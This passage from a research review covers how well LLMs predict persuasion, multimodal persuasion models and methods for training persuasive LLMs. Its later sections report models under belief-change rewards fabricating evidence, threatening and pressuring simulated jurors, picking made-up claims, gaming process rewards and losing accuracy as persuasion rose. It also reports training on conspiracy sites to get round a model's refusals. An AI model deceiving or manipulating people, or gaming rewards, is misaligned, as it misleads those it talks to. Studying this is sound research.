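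When Chen and colleagues repeated the test, seven of the eight models gave largely the same decisions, so random variation in the models' answers does not explain their poor match with the posters. Every pair of models also agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the posters (the lowest kappa between two models was 0.190). Taking a vote among several LLMs may therefore do little to correct their errors.

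### The cues that models and people weigh differently

To explain the decisions, Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly features of each post and reply were linked to success. The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that more of the feature went with more success, and a ratio below 1 means that it went with less.

| Feature | Posters | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
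| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite wording in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists or similar formatting in the reply | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

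The most important difference is in vocabulary. Posters were more likely to reward replies that used different words from their own, as Tan and colleagues had found, and this is one of the best-known cues to success on this forum. The LLMs were more likely to accept replies that used words similar to the post's.

Formatting is a weaker example. Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs respond more to it than people do, but the two odds ratios are almost equal. The LLM result is statistically significant partly because it pools decisions from eight models, giving it eight times as much data.

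They also found that LLMs gave too little weight to emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of simulated posters, though only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind. The LLMs accepted replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility too often (65.9%, against 57.1% for posters), and there is more data on these. How well the models matched people did not clearly depend on whether a post made a claim about facts, values or policy.

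### Comparable to people, but at what?

Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, reached the more favourable conclusion that LLMs perform about as well as people. They used political debates from debate.org and set three tasks, each with the possible answers "pro", "con" and "tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

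In the first task, four LLMs judged which debater had made the more convincing arguments. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of readers in 60.5% of debates, about as often as individual readers did (60.7%). The other three models did much worse, and Llama 2 scored below chance. The readers were giving their own opinions, though, and people might have matched the majority more often if they had tried to predict it. The task also measured how convincing readers found the arguments, not whether the arguments changed their minds.

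In the second task, the LLMs saw no message and had to predict a reader's position before the debate from traits such as age, party and religion. They were right 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 39% for crowd workers given the same information. In the third task, which added the text of the debate, they had to predict the reader's position afterwards. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and crowd workers 40%. A correct answer in this task doesn't show that a model can predict persuasion, because the reader may have held the same position before the debate.

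Matching human accuracy is a low standard in these last two tasks. For the second task, Rescala and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on readers' traits and their opinions on other issues. It was right 55% or 58% of the time (they report both figures), so the profiles contained useful information that neither the crowd workers nor the LLMs used well. Combining all four LLMs' answers raised accuracy, but only to 46% on that task and 47% on the third.

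The AI company Anthropic has published a dataset that comes closer to measuring persuasive effect. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument written by a person or an LLM, and rated their agreement again. Bozdag and colleagues cite early results in which LLMs ranked these arguments with only about 55% accuracy. They therefore warn against relying on LLM judges, but don't say how accurately people rank the same arguments.

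| Study or dataset | What the LLM had to predict | Random guessing | Best LLM result | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescala and colleagues | Which debater most readers found more convincing | 33% | 60.5% | 60.7% (individual readers) |
| Rescala and colleagues | A reader's position after a debate | 33% | 44% (one LLM) | 40% (crowd workers) |
| Labruna and colleagues | Which of two replies won a delta | 50% | 64.5% | None given |
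| Chen and colleagues | Whether a reply won a delta | 50% | 58.9% | None given |
| Anthropic's dataset | How arguments rank by persuasiveness | 50% if compared in pairs | About 55% | None given |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different benchmarks. Rescala and colleagues compared LLMs with other people who were judging or guessing, while Chen and colleagues compared them with the poster's own report of whether their mind had changed. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 shows that it was a poor substitute for the poster, but not that a human stranger would have done better.

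To find out, researchers could show Chen's replies to people and ask them to predict the deltas. If people were also right about 59% of the time, a post and a reply would probably reveal too little about the poster, whose response to a single message also depends partly on chance. Chen and colleagues gave the models no information about the posters' backgrounds because the dataset contains none. Results from the trained model in Rescala's study suggest that such information could help if a system also learns from real readers how to use it.

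## What can be learned from speech beyond the words?

People do much of their persuading aloud. Suppose a resident tells a public meeting in Milltown, "This road will bring lorries past our school." A transcript keeps her words but loses the pitch and loudness of her voice, her speed, and her pause before "our school". Linguists call the melody, stress and rhythm of speech its prosody. If a councillor talked over her, the transcript may also lose the overlap and show the two speakers' sentences one after the other.

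How much a transcript loses depends on the transcriber. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um" and stutter, so a system that only counts words can still pick up some hesitation. But the transcripts published by the US debate series Intelligence Squared leave hesitations out.

### Turning sound into numbers

In *Acoustic-Prosodic, Lexical and Demographic Cues to Persuasiveness in Competitive Debate Speeches*, Nguyen, Vente and colleagues used software to measure features such as pitch and loudness 100 times a second in 674 speeches from university debating tournaments. In *A Multimodal Predictive Model of Successful Debaters*, Brilman and Scherer also measured each voice on a scale from breathy to tense.

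A seven-minute speech gives 42,000 readings of each feature, but a simple classifier needs the same number of inputs for every speech, however long. *Preserving Intermediate Objectives* (2017) therefore reduces each feature to its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range. The range can distinguish a lively speaker from a monotonous one with the same average pitch. But these statistics leave out timing, so they can't show whether a speaker's voice rose on "school" or on "the".

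Neural networks can instead learn their own features from the sound. In an audio language model, one network turns short slices of sound into lists of numbers that an LLM can process alongside words. A user can then ask in plain English whether the speaker sounds hesitant. Many voice assistants, however, transcribe the speech first and give the LLM only the text, without the prosody.

### What the labels record

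In 2014, Park and colleagues released the best-known collection of persuasive videos, a set of 1,000 film reviews from the website ExpoTV. *Verbal Behaviors and Persuasiveness in Online Multimedia Content* (Chatterjee, Park and colleagues) explains that three crowd workers scored each reviewer's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. Nobody checked whether viewers went to see the film, so the labels record only how persuasive the reviewers seemed to the raters.

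Oxford-style debates come closer to measuring persuasive effect. The audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. If support for a motion rises from 30% to 40% while opposition rises from 50% to 55%, the supporters win, although most of the audience opposes the motion. The votes are counted for a whole team, so they don't show which speaker changed people's minds. On Qipashuo, a Chinese television debate show, 100 audience members can change their votes at any time, which gives a separate result for each speech. Neither format has a control group.

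Two other datasets label what speakers do. VivesDebate-Speech contains 29 debates in Catalan, with labels marking where each unit of argument begins and ends. Werewolf Among Us contains 199 games, and in most of them players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. Annotators marked which of six strategies, if any, appeared in each of 26,647 utterances. The strategies include accusation and defence. Annotators also recorded who voted against whom at the end, so researchers can compare the strategies with the votes.

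### Combining words, sound and face

In early fusion, developers combine the measurements of words, sound and image into one list and give it to a single model. The model can learn from combinations, such as how a flat voice changes the meaning of "what a lovely road". But noise in one type of measurement can also obscure useful information in another.

In late fusion, each channel has its own model, and the system combines their predictions. If the models for words, sound and face give a speaker a 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 chance of winning, averaging them gives 0.5. The system in *Deep Multimodal Fusion For Persuasiveness Prediction* instead passes the predictions to another neural network, which learns how much to rely on each. Either way, the combining step receives only the predictions, so it can't use information about which word went with which tone.

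Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *M2P2*, wanted a system that could rely less on a channel when it was unreliable. In their debate videos, the camera sometimes showed one person's face while another was speaking, and advertisements garbled the subtitles from which their software read the words. M2P2 works in four steps:

1. It takes 73 measures of the voice, averaged over each half second, a description of the speaker's face twice a second, and the words. A separate transformer reduces each of the three sequences to 16 numbers.
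2. An alignment module extracts what the channels have in common. Training penalises differences between the three sets of numbers, and the module then averages them.
3. A second module keeps the channels separate but gives each a weight. Three small reference models each predict the result from one channel, and the channels with lower errors get higher weights.
4. A final network combines the output of both modules with the number of votes before the speech and the length of the speech.

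In the third step, a channel m whose reference model has error L_m gets this target weight:

target weight of m = e^(−βL_m) / (sum of e^(−βL) over all three channels)

Bai's team set β to 50. Suppose the errors are 0.010 for words, 0.015 for the face and 0.020 for sound. Multiplying each error by −50 and taking the exponential gives 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37. Dividing these by their sum gives target weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Every weight starts at one-third and moves halfway to its target after each round of training, so the weight for words rises to 0.38 after the first round.

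The median weights in the trained system were 0.42 for words, 0.33 for the face and 0.24 for sound, almost the same as in this invented example. These weights do not reliably show how useful each channel is. Sound alone predicted votes slightly better than the face alone, and the final network can amplify an input with a low weight.

### How much sound and image add

| Data | What the system predicts | Words alone | With sound or image |
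|---|---|---|---|
| 300 review videos | Whether raters found the speaker persuasive | 76.7% accuracy | 78.6% with pauses, stutters and speaking rate |
| 205 Qipashuo speeches | Votes after a speech | Typical error of 12.6 votes in 100 | 10.5 votes with voice and face |
| VivesDebate-Speech, 3 test debates | Where arguments begin and end | Macro F1 of 0.49 | 0.51 with sound |
| Werewolf Among Us, 151 YouTube games | Strategy of each utterance | Average F1 of 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.71 with video |

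The gain on the review videos amounts to five or six videos out of 300 and is not statistically significant. Chatterjee and colleagues also left out the 700 videos with middling scores, which made the task easier. A classifier using only measures of hesitation was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "unpersuasive". Training separate classifiers for positive and negative reviews helped much more, raising the accuracy achieved with words alone to 83.9%.

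Qipashuo shows the clearest benefit, but the benefit depends on how the system combines the channels. When Bai and colleagues removed the alignment module, M2P2's mean squared error rose from 0.011 to 0.018, worse than the 0.016 it achieved with words alone. Four earlier methods, including early and late fusion, had errors of 0.015 to 0.020. Simply adding sound and image therefore did little or no good. It is also unclear how much the speeches contributed to any version's predictions, because every version also used the previous vote and the length of the speech. Bai's team tested seven reduced versions, but none used only those two inputs.

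*VivesDebate-Speech* (Ruiz-Dolz and Iranzo-Sánchez, 2023) tested whether sound helps to find arguments in debates. The system first divided each debate into segments and then decided which segments contained arguments. Speakers often pause or change their intonation between points, and using sound to find the boundaries raised macro F1 from 0.49 to 0.51, although with only three test debates this difference could easily be chance. Using sound for the second step as well lowered the score to 0.43. The comparison favours text, because the text classifier received corrected transcripts instead of the error-prone output of speech recognition.

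*Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) added video to three language models, which improved their results on the YouTube recordings of Werewolf games by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. When the models also had the five previous utterances, video added at most 1.4 points. Video seemed to help most with accusations, questions and calls for action, perhaps because players point or turn their heads while making them. Lai's team did not test sound.

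All these datasets are small, and none of the systems is newer than 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what a current audio language model could learn from a voice.

### Finding an argument and predicting its effect

Using pauses to find where an argument starts does not show whether the argument persuades anyone. In the Werewolf data, Lai and colleagues tried to predict whether one player would vote against another, using both players' strategies and the voter's starting role. Given one pair where this happened and one where it didn't, their model ranked them correctly 54.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The model only counted strategies and did not use what players said, so a richer one might do better.

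Models can predict the outcome of a debate fairly well from its transcript. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tested a model on each of 118 Intelligence Squared debates after training it on the other 117. A classifier based on language features, such as pronouns, questions and emotional words, picked the winner 66.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.7% when the model also estimated which topics were strong for each side. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for the abolitionists however they word the point.

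The model had no labels showing which topics were strong. It learned that winning teams' strong topics tended to come with "we" and negative emotion, and weak ones with "you" and cheerful language, and then applied these patterns to new subjects. Three people who didn't know the results also judged a larger share of the winners' topics to be strong (44.4%, against 30.1% for the losers), though they agreed only weakly with each other (alpha 0.32).

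The 73.7% accuracy is slightly inflated for two reasons. Wang and colleagues tried eight versions of the model on the same debates, with accuracies from 67.8% to 73.7%, and reported the best. The transcripts also include notes of the audience's applause and laughter, and without them accuracy was 72.0%.

Brilman and Scherer predicted the winning team in the same debate series with 85% accuracy, using voice, face and simple counts of words. That is 11 points higher than Wang's team achieved with transcripts, but voice and face may not explain the difference. Brilman and Scherer left out the six closest of their 36 debates, which are probably the hardest to predict, while Wang's team excluded only a tie. With 30 debates, the margin of error is also about 13 points either way. Their system analysed only the opening and closing speeches, so it missed the interruptions and overlapping talk of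 the question round. Bai's team reported 63.9% accuracy for M2P2 on one-minute clips from the series, but gave no figure for words alone.

### Delivery, speaker or microphone?

Even when sound does improve a prediction, the speaker's delivery may not be the reason. A voice also reveals sex, approximate age and accent, and a recording reveals something about the microphone and the room. Nguyen and colleagues are among the few to compare delivery with identity. They tried to explain the scores that judges gave to tournament speeches:

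| Information used | Share of the variation in scores explained |
|---|---|
| Sound | 18% |
| Demographics | 24% |
| Words | 31% |
| Words and demographics | 40% |

Demographics here include the ranking of the speaker's university, whether English was the speaker's first language, and the mix of men and women among the judges and debaters. These facts explained more than the sound of the voice, although the rules required judges to consider only the arguments. Highly ranked universities may train better debaters, so this need not be bias.

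Words and delivery are also hard to separate. Frequent "ums" were associated with lower scores, and Nguyen's team counted them as words. Speeches with more characters were associated with higher scores, but because every speaker had about seven minutes, the character count partly reflects how fast they talked.

Loudness was among the strongest sound features, but the loudness of a recording depends on how close the microphone was as well as on the speaker. Recording quality varied between competitions. If average scores did too, a model could have used loudness to identify the competition. Sound explained 18% of the variation for men but only 6% for women, and the figure for women was very unstable because the data included only 199 of their speeches.

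Chatterjee's team kept all of a speaker's recordings in either the training data or the test data, so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognising a familiar voice. A classifier tested this way can still give higher scores to deep voices or expensive microphones if these tend to go with high ratings. Lai's team found that video did not help a model trained on YouTube games when they tested it on games from another source, whereas the text-only models transferred well. They suspect that the footage differs much more between the two sources than the language does.

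### Changing the voice and keeping the words

Experiments can separate the effect of delivery from that of the words by presenting the same words in different forms. In *Who Is Persuasive?*, Mohammadi, Park and colleagues gave nine crowd workers film reviews as text, sound or video. Each worker got a given review in only one form. The workers rated reviewers as more persuasive on video than in text. The text and sound versions included a photograph of the reviewer's face, so appearance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, unrehearsed speech reads awkwardly on a page, which may have lowered the ratings for text.

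Speech can be less persuasive than writing. In older experiments that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, difficult messages were more persuasive in writing. Likeable speakers were more persuasive on tape or video, and unlikeable ones were more persuasive in print.

Synthetic speech lets researchers change the tone without changing the speaker or the microphone. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested female synthetic voices in Mandarin. When the voice used an authoritative tone to promote one answer to a question, the share of people who chose it rose from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, an emotional tone raised average interest in buying from 3.12 to 3.76, but exaggerating the emotion made no significant difference. These experiments are much stronger evidence that delivery matters than any of the correlations in debate recordings. They tested quick choices, though,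 and someone who follows a confident voice on an unfamiliar question may not do so on a political issue they care about.

There is less evidence on spoken conversations with LLMs. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 24 people who talked to an LLM with a synthetic voice changed their beliefs more than a control group did, but they could also read the transcript. The contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) took place entirely in writing, so the human experts who lost to the AI could not use their voices.

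## How do systems generate persuasive language?

Most systems that generate persuasion work in text. They must decide what to say and how to say it, and many older systems handled these separately. Bozdag and colleagues describe a bargaining system from 2018 that chose a move, such as a counter-offer, and then wrote a sentence to carry it out. Its developers could improve the choice of moves without changing the part that wrote the sentences.

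IBM's Project Debater produced whole speeches in a similar way. It mined arguments from text, organised them and rebutted human experts in live debates. The quality of such a system's case is limited by the arguments it finds. For a debate about the Milltown bypass, it would collect arguments about lorries, cost and trade, arrange them into a case, and look for ones that answer the opponent.

*Persuasive Natural Language Generation* (Duerr and Gloor, 2021) reviewed 77 articles and found that researchers had concentrated on identifying persuasive language and had hardly addressed generating it. One obstacle is that a system can't learn to persuade without some sign that a message worked. Developers rarely have a direct measure of persuasion, so they use a substitute, and the system learns to write whatever scores well on it.

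### PersuasionForGood and the systems trained on it

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 conversations for dialogue systems to learn from. They paired online workers at random and asked one worker in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to donate, and 54% of the workers who had been asked to donate gave something.

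Annotators labelled the ten strategies in 300 of the conversations. Seven are appeals, such as foot-in-the-door (asking for a small sum before a larger one). The other three are questions, such as whether the person has given to charity before.

The private donations are a much better sign of success than what people said in the chat. Of the 236 people who agreed to donate during the labelled conversations, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. A system trained on promises would count all of them as successes. Even the donations don't show who would have given anyway. The only strategy significantly linked to donating was explaining how to donate, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who already meant to give may have asked for that information.

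Several teams trained chatbots on these conversations. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes one that mixes persuasion with factual answers and small talk. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) describes another whose training reward had five parts: persuasion, emotion, a match between politeness and strategy, coherence, and avoiding repetition. A reply can earn much of that reward by being polite, coherent and not repetitive, even if it doesn't lead to a donation.

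### Instructions, facts and reader profiles

An LLM can write persuasively without any of this training. A developer can tell it to argue against the bypass by telling one family's story. The developer is then relying on theory that stories persuade, and the only sign of success is that the model followed the instruction. Theory can be a poor guide to which strategies work best. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that two well-studied strategies did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The two were moral reframing, which appeals to the audience's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out people's views before arguing.

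LLMs also make things up. PersuaBot, which Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. An LLM drafts a natural reply.
2. The system works out which persuasion strategies the draft uses.
3. It replaces any unsupported claim with retrieved facts that serve the same strategy.

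If a draft said that a similar bypass had doubled accidents in the next town, and PersuaBot found no source for that, it might substitute the council's figure of 400 lorries a day. Furumai and colleagues report that PersuaBot was more persuasive than earlier systems in conversations about donations, recommendations and health. However, the system checks only whether a source supports each claim. Because it looks for facts that help its case, the reply as a whole can mislead even if every sentence is true, which is a form of card stacking.

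Systems can also tailor a message to information about the reader, such as age, politics or personality. Tailoring uses the message's fit with this profile as a proxy for persuasiveness, but a message can fit well without changing anyone's mind. In the charity conversations, emotional appeals seemed to work better on extroverts, but this finding comes from 252 people and many comparisons. In the much larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, three personalisation methods added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none added more than one point.

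### Learning from examples and from pairs

Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of persuasion, which raises the probability it assigns to each next word in them. They first have to decide which examples are good. PersuasionBench judged them by engagement with companies' tweets. When the examples are conversations, success also depends on how stubborn the listener was, as it does with deltas on ChangeMyView. This may be why Hackenburg's team found no significant gain (0.26 points) from fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

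Preference optimisation uses pairs instead. The model sees a winning and a losing argument for the same claim and learns to favour the winner. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used a version with this loss, which training tries to bring down to zero:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

h = log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))

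Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an argument, and π_ref is the probability it assigned before this stage. The setting τ controls how far the model should move. If τ is 0.5, the target for h is 1, so a model that was initially equally likely to write either argument should end up about 2.7 times as likely to write the winner as the loser. Going past the target also increases the loss, which stops the model from pushing a preference to extremes.

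Dalmiere's team built the pairs from Anthropic's dataset, in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. In each pair, the argument followed by the larger shift in ratings was labeled more persuasive, and the two shifts had to differ by more than two points. If different people read the two arguments, though, an argument could lose here too because its readers were stubborn.

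Their experiment, published in October 2026, compared successive stages of training. They first trained a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) on conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse requests to be more persuasive. They then fine-tuned it on Anthropic's arguments and finally applied preference optimisation. The 835 American participants read about ten political issues, in either neutral texts or texts written by GPT-4 or one of the three trained versions.

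| Texts | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same, after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| The same, after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation added only 0.03, which is not significant. Dalmiere and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on persuasive data makes a model more persuasive. But they didn't test the Llama model without the earlier stage that trained it to imitate conspiracy websites. That stage may have made the model worse at arguing about the penny or the Supreme Court, and persuasive fine-tuning may partly have repaired the damage. The preference stage also reused the fine-tuning data, so the model had little new to learn from it.

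GPT-4's failure is also odd, because in Hackenburg's experiment a 200-word message by the related model GPT-4o moved British readers by about 7 points out of 100. The prompts or texts in the newer study may have made GPT-4 less persuasive, so its failure there is weak evidence about general-purpose models.

### Choosing among candidate replies

A system can also become more persuasive without any change to the model that writes. Hackenburg's team trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. At each turn, the writing model produced 12 or 20 candidates, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction:

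chosen reply = the candidate y that maximises r(c, y)

where c is the conversation so far and r is the predicted change. Three invented candidates for a Milltown resident who supports the bypass show how this works:

| Candidate reply | Predicted change (points) |
|---|---|
| "I can see why you want a quieter high street." | 2.6 |
| "The council expects 400 lorries a day to pass the school." | 4.1 |
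| "Bypasses double the rate of childhood asthma." | 5.3 |

The system sends the third reply, although the claim is made up, because r doesn't measure truth. The system can also misjudge a reply's effect. If all three replies would actually move the resident by 3 points, it would still pick the one whose effect it overestimates most, and would gain nothing by choosing.

The method added 2.32 points to the effect of open-weight models and raised the small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg's team suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

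### Which levers worked, and what they did to accuracy

These results come from three experiments in which 76,977 British adults took part and 19 LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. An LLM with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

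| Lever | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.59 | Higher in larger models, if later training was the same |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, with open-weight models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with open-weight models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
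| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 over the basic prompt | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | Not reported |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training, the training a developer adds after a model has learned from general text. That difference was larger than the 3.19-point gain Hackenburg's team would expect from a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest models then available. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the training made the model more persuasive. The newest models in the experiment date from early 2025, before the contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

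Most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them include more information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The team assigned prompts at random, so there is good evidence that asking for facts increases persuasion. The evidence that the number of facts causes the increase is weaker, because a prompt that asks for evidence also changes a reply's tone and structure.

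Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The team selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22 checkable claims each rather than about 6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate rather than 16%.

Hackenburg's team think the false claims probably were not what persuaded people. Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their better evidence is that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

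### Reinforcement learning with belief as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes messages, receives a score for each one and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. This takes thousands of conversations, so developers usually get the scores from a simulated reader.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. One LLM played the prosecutor and another the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to spot. After three rounds, it received this reward:

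r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's stated probability of convicting before and after the exchange, and f is a score for using the right format.

The prosecutors became very good at shifting the juror's belief. With a juror who started at 0.1, where the largest possible shift was 0.9, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also became pushier, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which seems meant for an LLM that has to report a number and would probably puzzle a human juror.

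To discourage bad behaviour, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 misaligned strategies, including false information and threats, that a prosecutor used. Suppose a prosecutor can raise the juror's score from 0.1 to 0.9 with an invented witness and a threat, or to 0.5 honestly. Leaving out the format score, the original reward is 0.8 for the first approach and 0.4 for the second. The penalty reduces the first reward to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the honest approach now has the higher reward.

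The penalty cut the number of misaligned strategies by 55% to 57%, or by 60% to 72% if the model had first learned from clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini. The models' persuasiveness improved much less than it had without the penalty. Other remedies did little by themselves. Clean examples and a list of forbidden strategies helped at first, but the models went back to misaligned strategies once training rewarded only belief change. Models trained to recognise invented claims did so almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

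The penalty results warrant some caution because the LLM that played the juror also identified which strategies a prosecutor had used, both in training and in the final test. A model could score well by learning what this particular LLM fails to detect.

Fabrication was among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift in the simulated juror, whereas false claims gave no clear advantage with Hackenburg's human participants. The simulated juror may be easier to mislead than people. It also had no way to check a claim about an 18th-century burglary, while British adults already know something about taxes or the health service.

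A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation has another weakness, which is that it doesn't show which message helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore measure the simulated reader's belief after every turn. They put three yes-or-no questions to it, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before, and read the probabilities it gives to each answer:

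B = average of P(yes) − P(no) over the three questions

reward for a turn = (B after the turn − B before it) / 2

If the average probability of "yes" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and "no" has the remaining probability, B rises from −0.8 to −0.2 and the reward for the turn is 0.3. The system adds these rewards, multiplied by a weight λ, to a reward for the final decision and the overall strategy.

The trained model won full acceptance in 35.8% of 120 test scenarios with λ at 0, 52.5% with λ at 0.5, and 30.0% with λ at 1. With λ at 1, the model had learned to make the simulated readers feel receptive without getting a decision from them. They ended up just as favourable on the three questions as they did at 0.5, but fewer said yes.

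### Bayesian persuasion: choosing what to reveal

Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, is an economic theory of persuasion without lies. A sender decides in advance what information a listener will receive. The listener knows the sender's aims and method, and updates their beliefs correctly.

Suppose a Milltown resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the bypass would endanger the school, and will vote against it if that chance reaches 50%. The campaign against the road can commission a traffic study and choose its design, but must publish the result. Without a study, the resident votes for the road. A perfectly accurate study has a 20% chance of finding the road dangerous, in which case the resident votes against it.

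A less accurate study serves the campaign better. Suppose it always reports "dangerous" when the road is dangerous, and in a quarter of cases when the road is safe. The chance of a "dangerous" result is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. A resident who knows all this and sees that result will put the danger at 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%, which is just enough to vote against. This doubles the campaign's chance of winning the vote, from 0.2 to 0.4, without deceiving anyone about how the study works.

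The campaign can choose how to spread the resident's possible beliefs after the study, but it can't raise their average. Those beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to the original belief, which here is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0% = 20%.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design a reward for reinforcement learning. A simulated reader states its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), reads the model's messages and states its position again. In simplified form:

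r = v(a) − v₀

where v(a) is the score of the reader's final position and v₀ is the score the sender could expect from the reader's prior belief. Moving a reader from 3 to 5 earns 2.

The setup uses the theory's terms but lacks some of its protections. The reader doesn't know how the model chooses its messages, and many of the claims come from online debates that no study could settle. The reward doesn't depend on whether a message is true, so the model could take the same shortcut as Wei's prosecutors.

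Training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Cheng and You also tested it on simulated readers not used in training. With one of them, a Mistral model, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. The improvement carried over, but changing the reader made far more difference than training the persuader. Even the untrained model looked about six times as persuasive with Mistral as with the original reader.

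Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations. These reviewers generally found the simulated reader's changes of position reasonable, but Cheng and You did not measure whether the messages changed the reviewers' own views.

Another approach is to train the simulated reader to update its beliefs as a mathematical model of human thinking predicts. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a reward of 1 minus the difference between the predicted belief and the one the reader reports. If the mathematical model predicts a belief of 0.60 and the simulated reader reports 0.75, the reward is 0.85. This training makes the reader more predictable, but it makes the reader more like a human only if the mathematical model describes people well.

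## How much does generated persuasion move people?

Only an experiment with people can show how far generated messages move them. Suppose researchers want to test a chatbot that argues against the Milltown bypass. They ask 1,000 residents how strongly they oppose the road, from 0 to 100. They then assign each resident at random to talk either to this chatbot or to a control chatbot that discusses gardening. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. The averages might look like this:

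| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the bypass | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Discussed gardening | 40 | 43 | 42 |

Residents who discussed the bypass moved by 12 points, while those who discussed gardening moved by 3, perhaps because the first question made them think about the bypass. The immediate effect is the difference between the two groups after the conversations, which is 52 − 43 = 9 points. A month later the difference is 4 points, so 44% of the effect has lasted. The comparison is fair because residents are randomly assigned to a chatbot. Asking for their views beforehand makes the estimate more precise.

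A nine-point shift on this scale does not mean that 9% of residents changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 still supports the road.

Most published figures measure immediate effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from one of their 2025 experiments a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

### The earlier picture: rough parity

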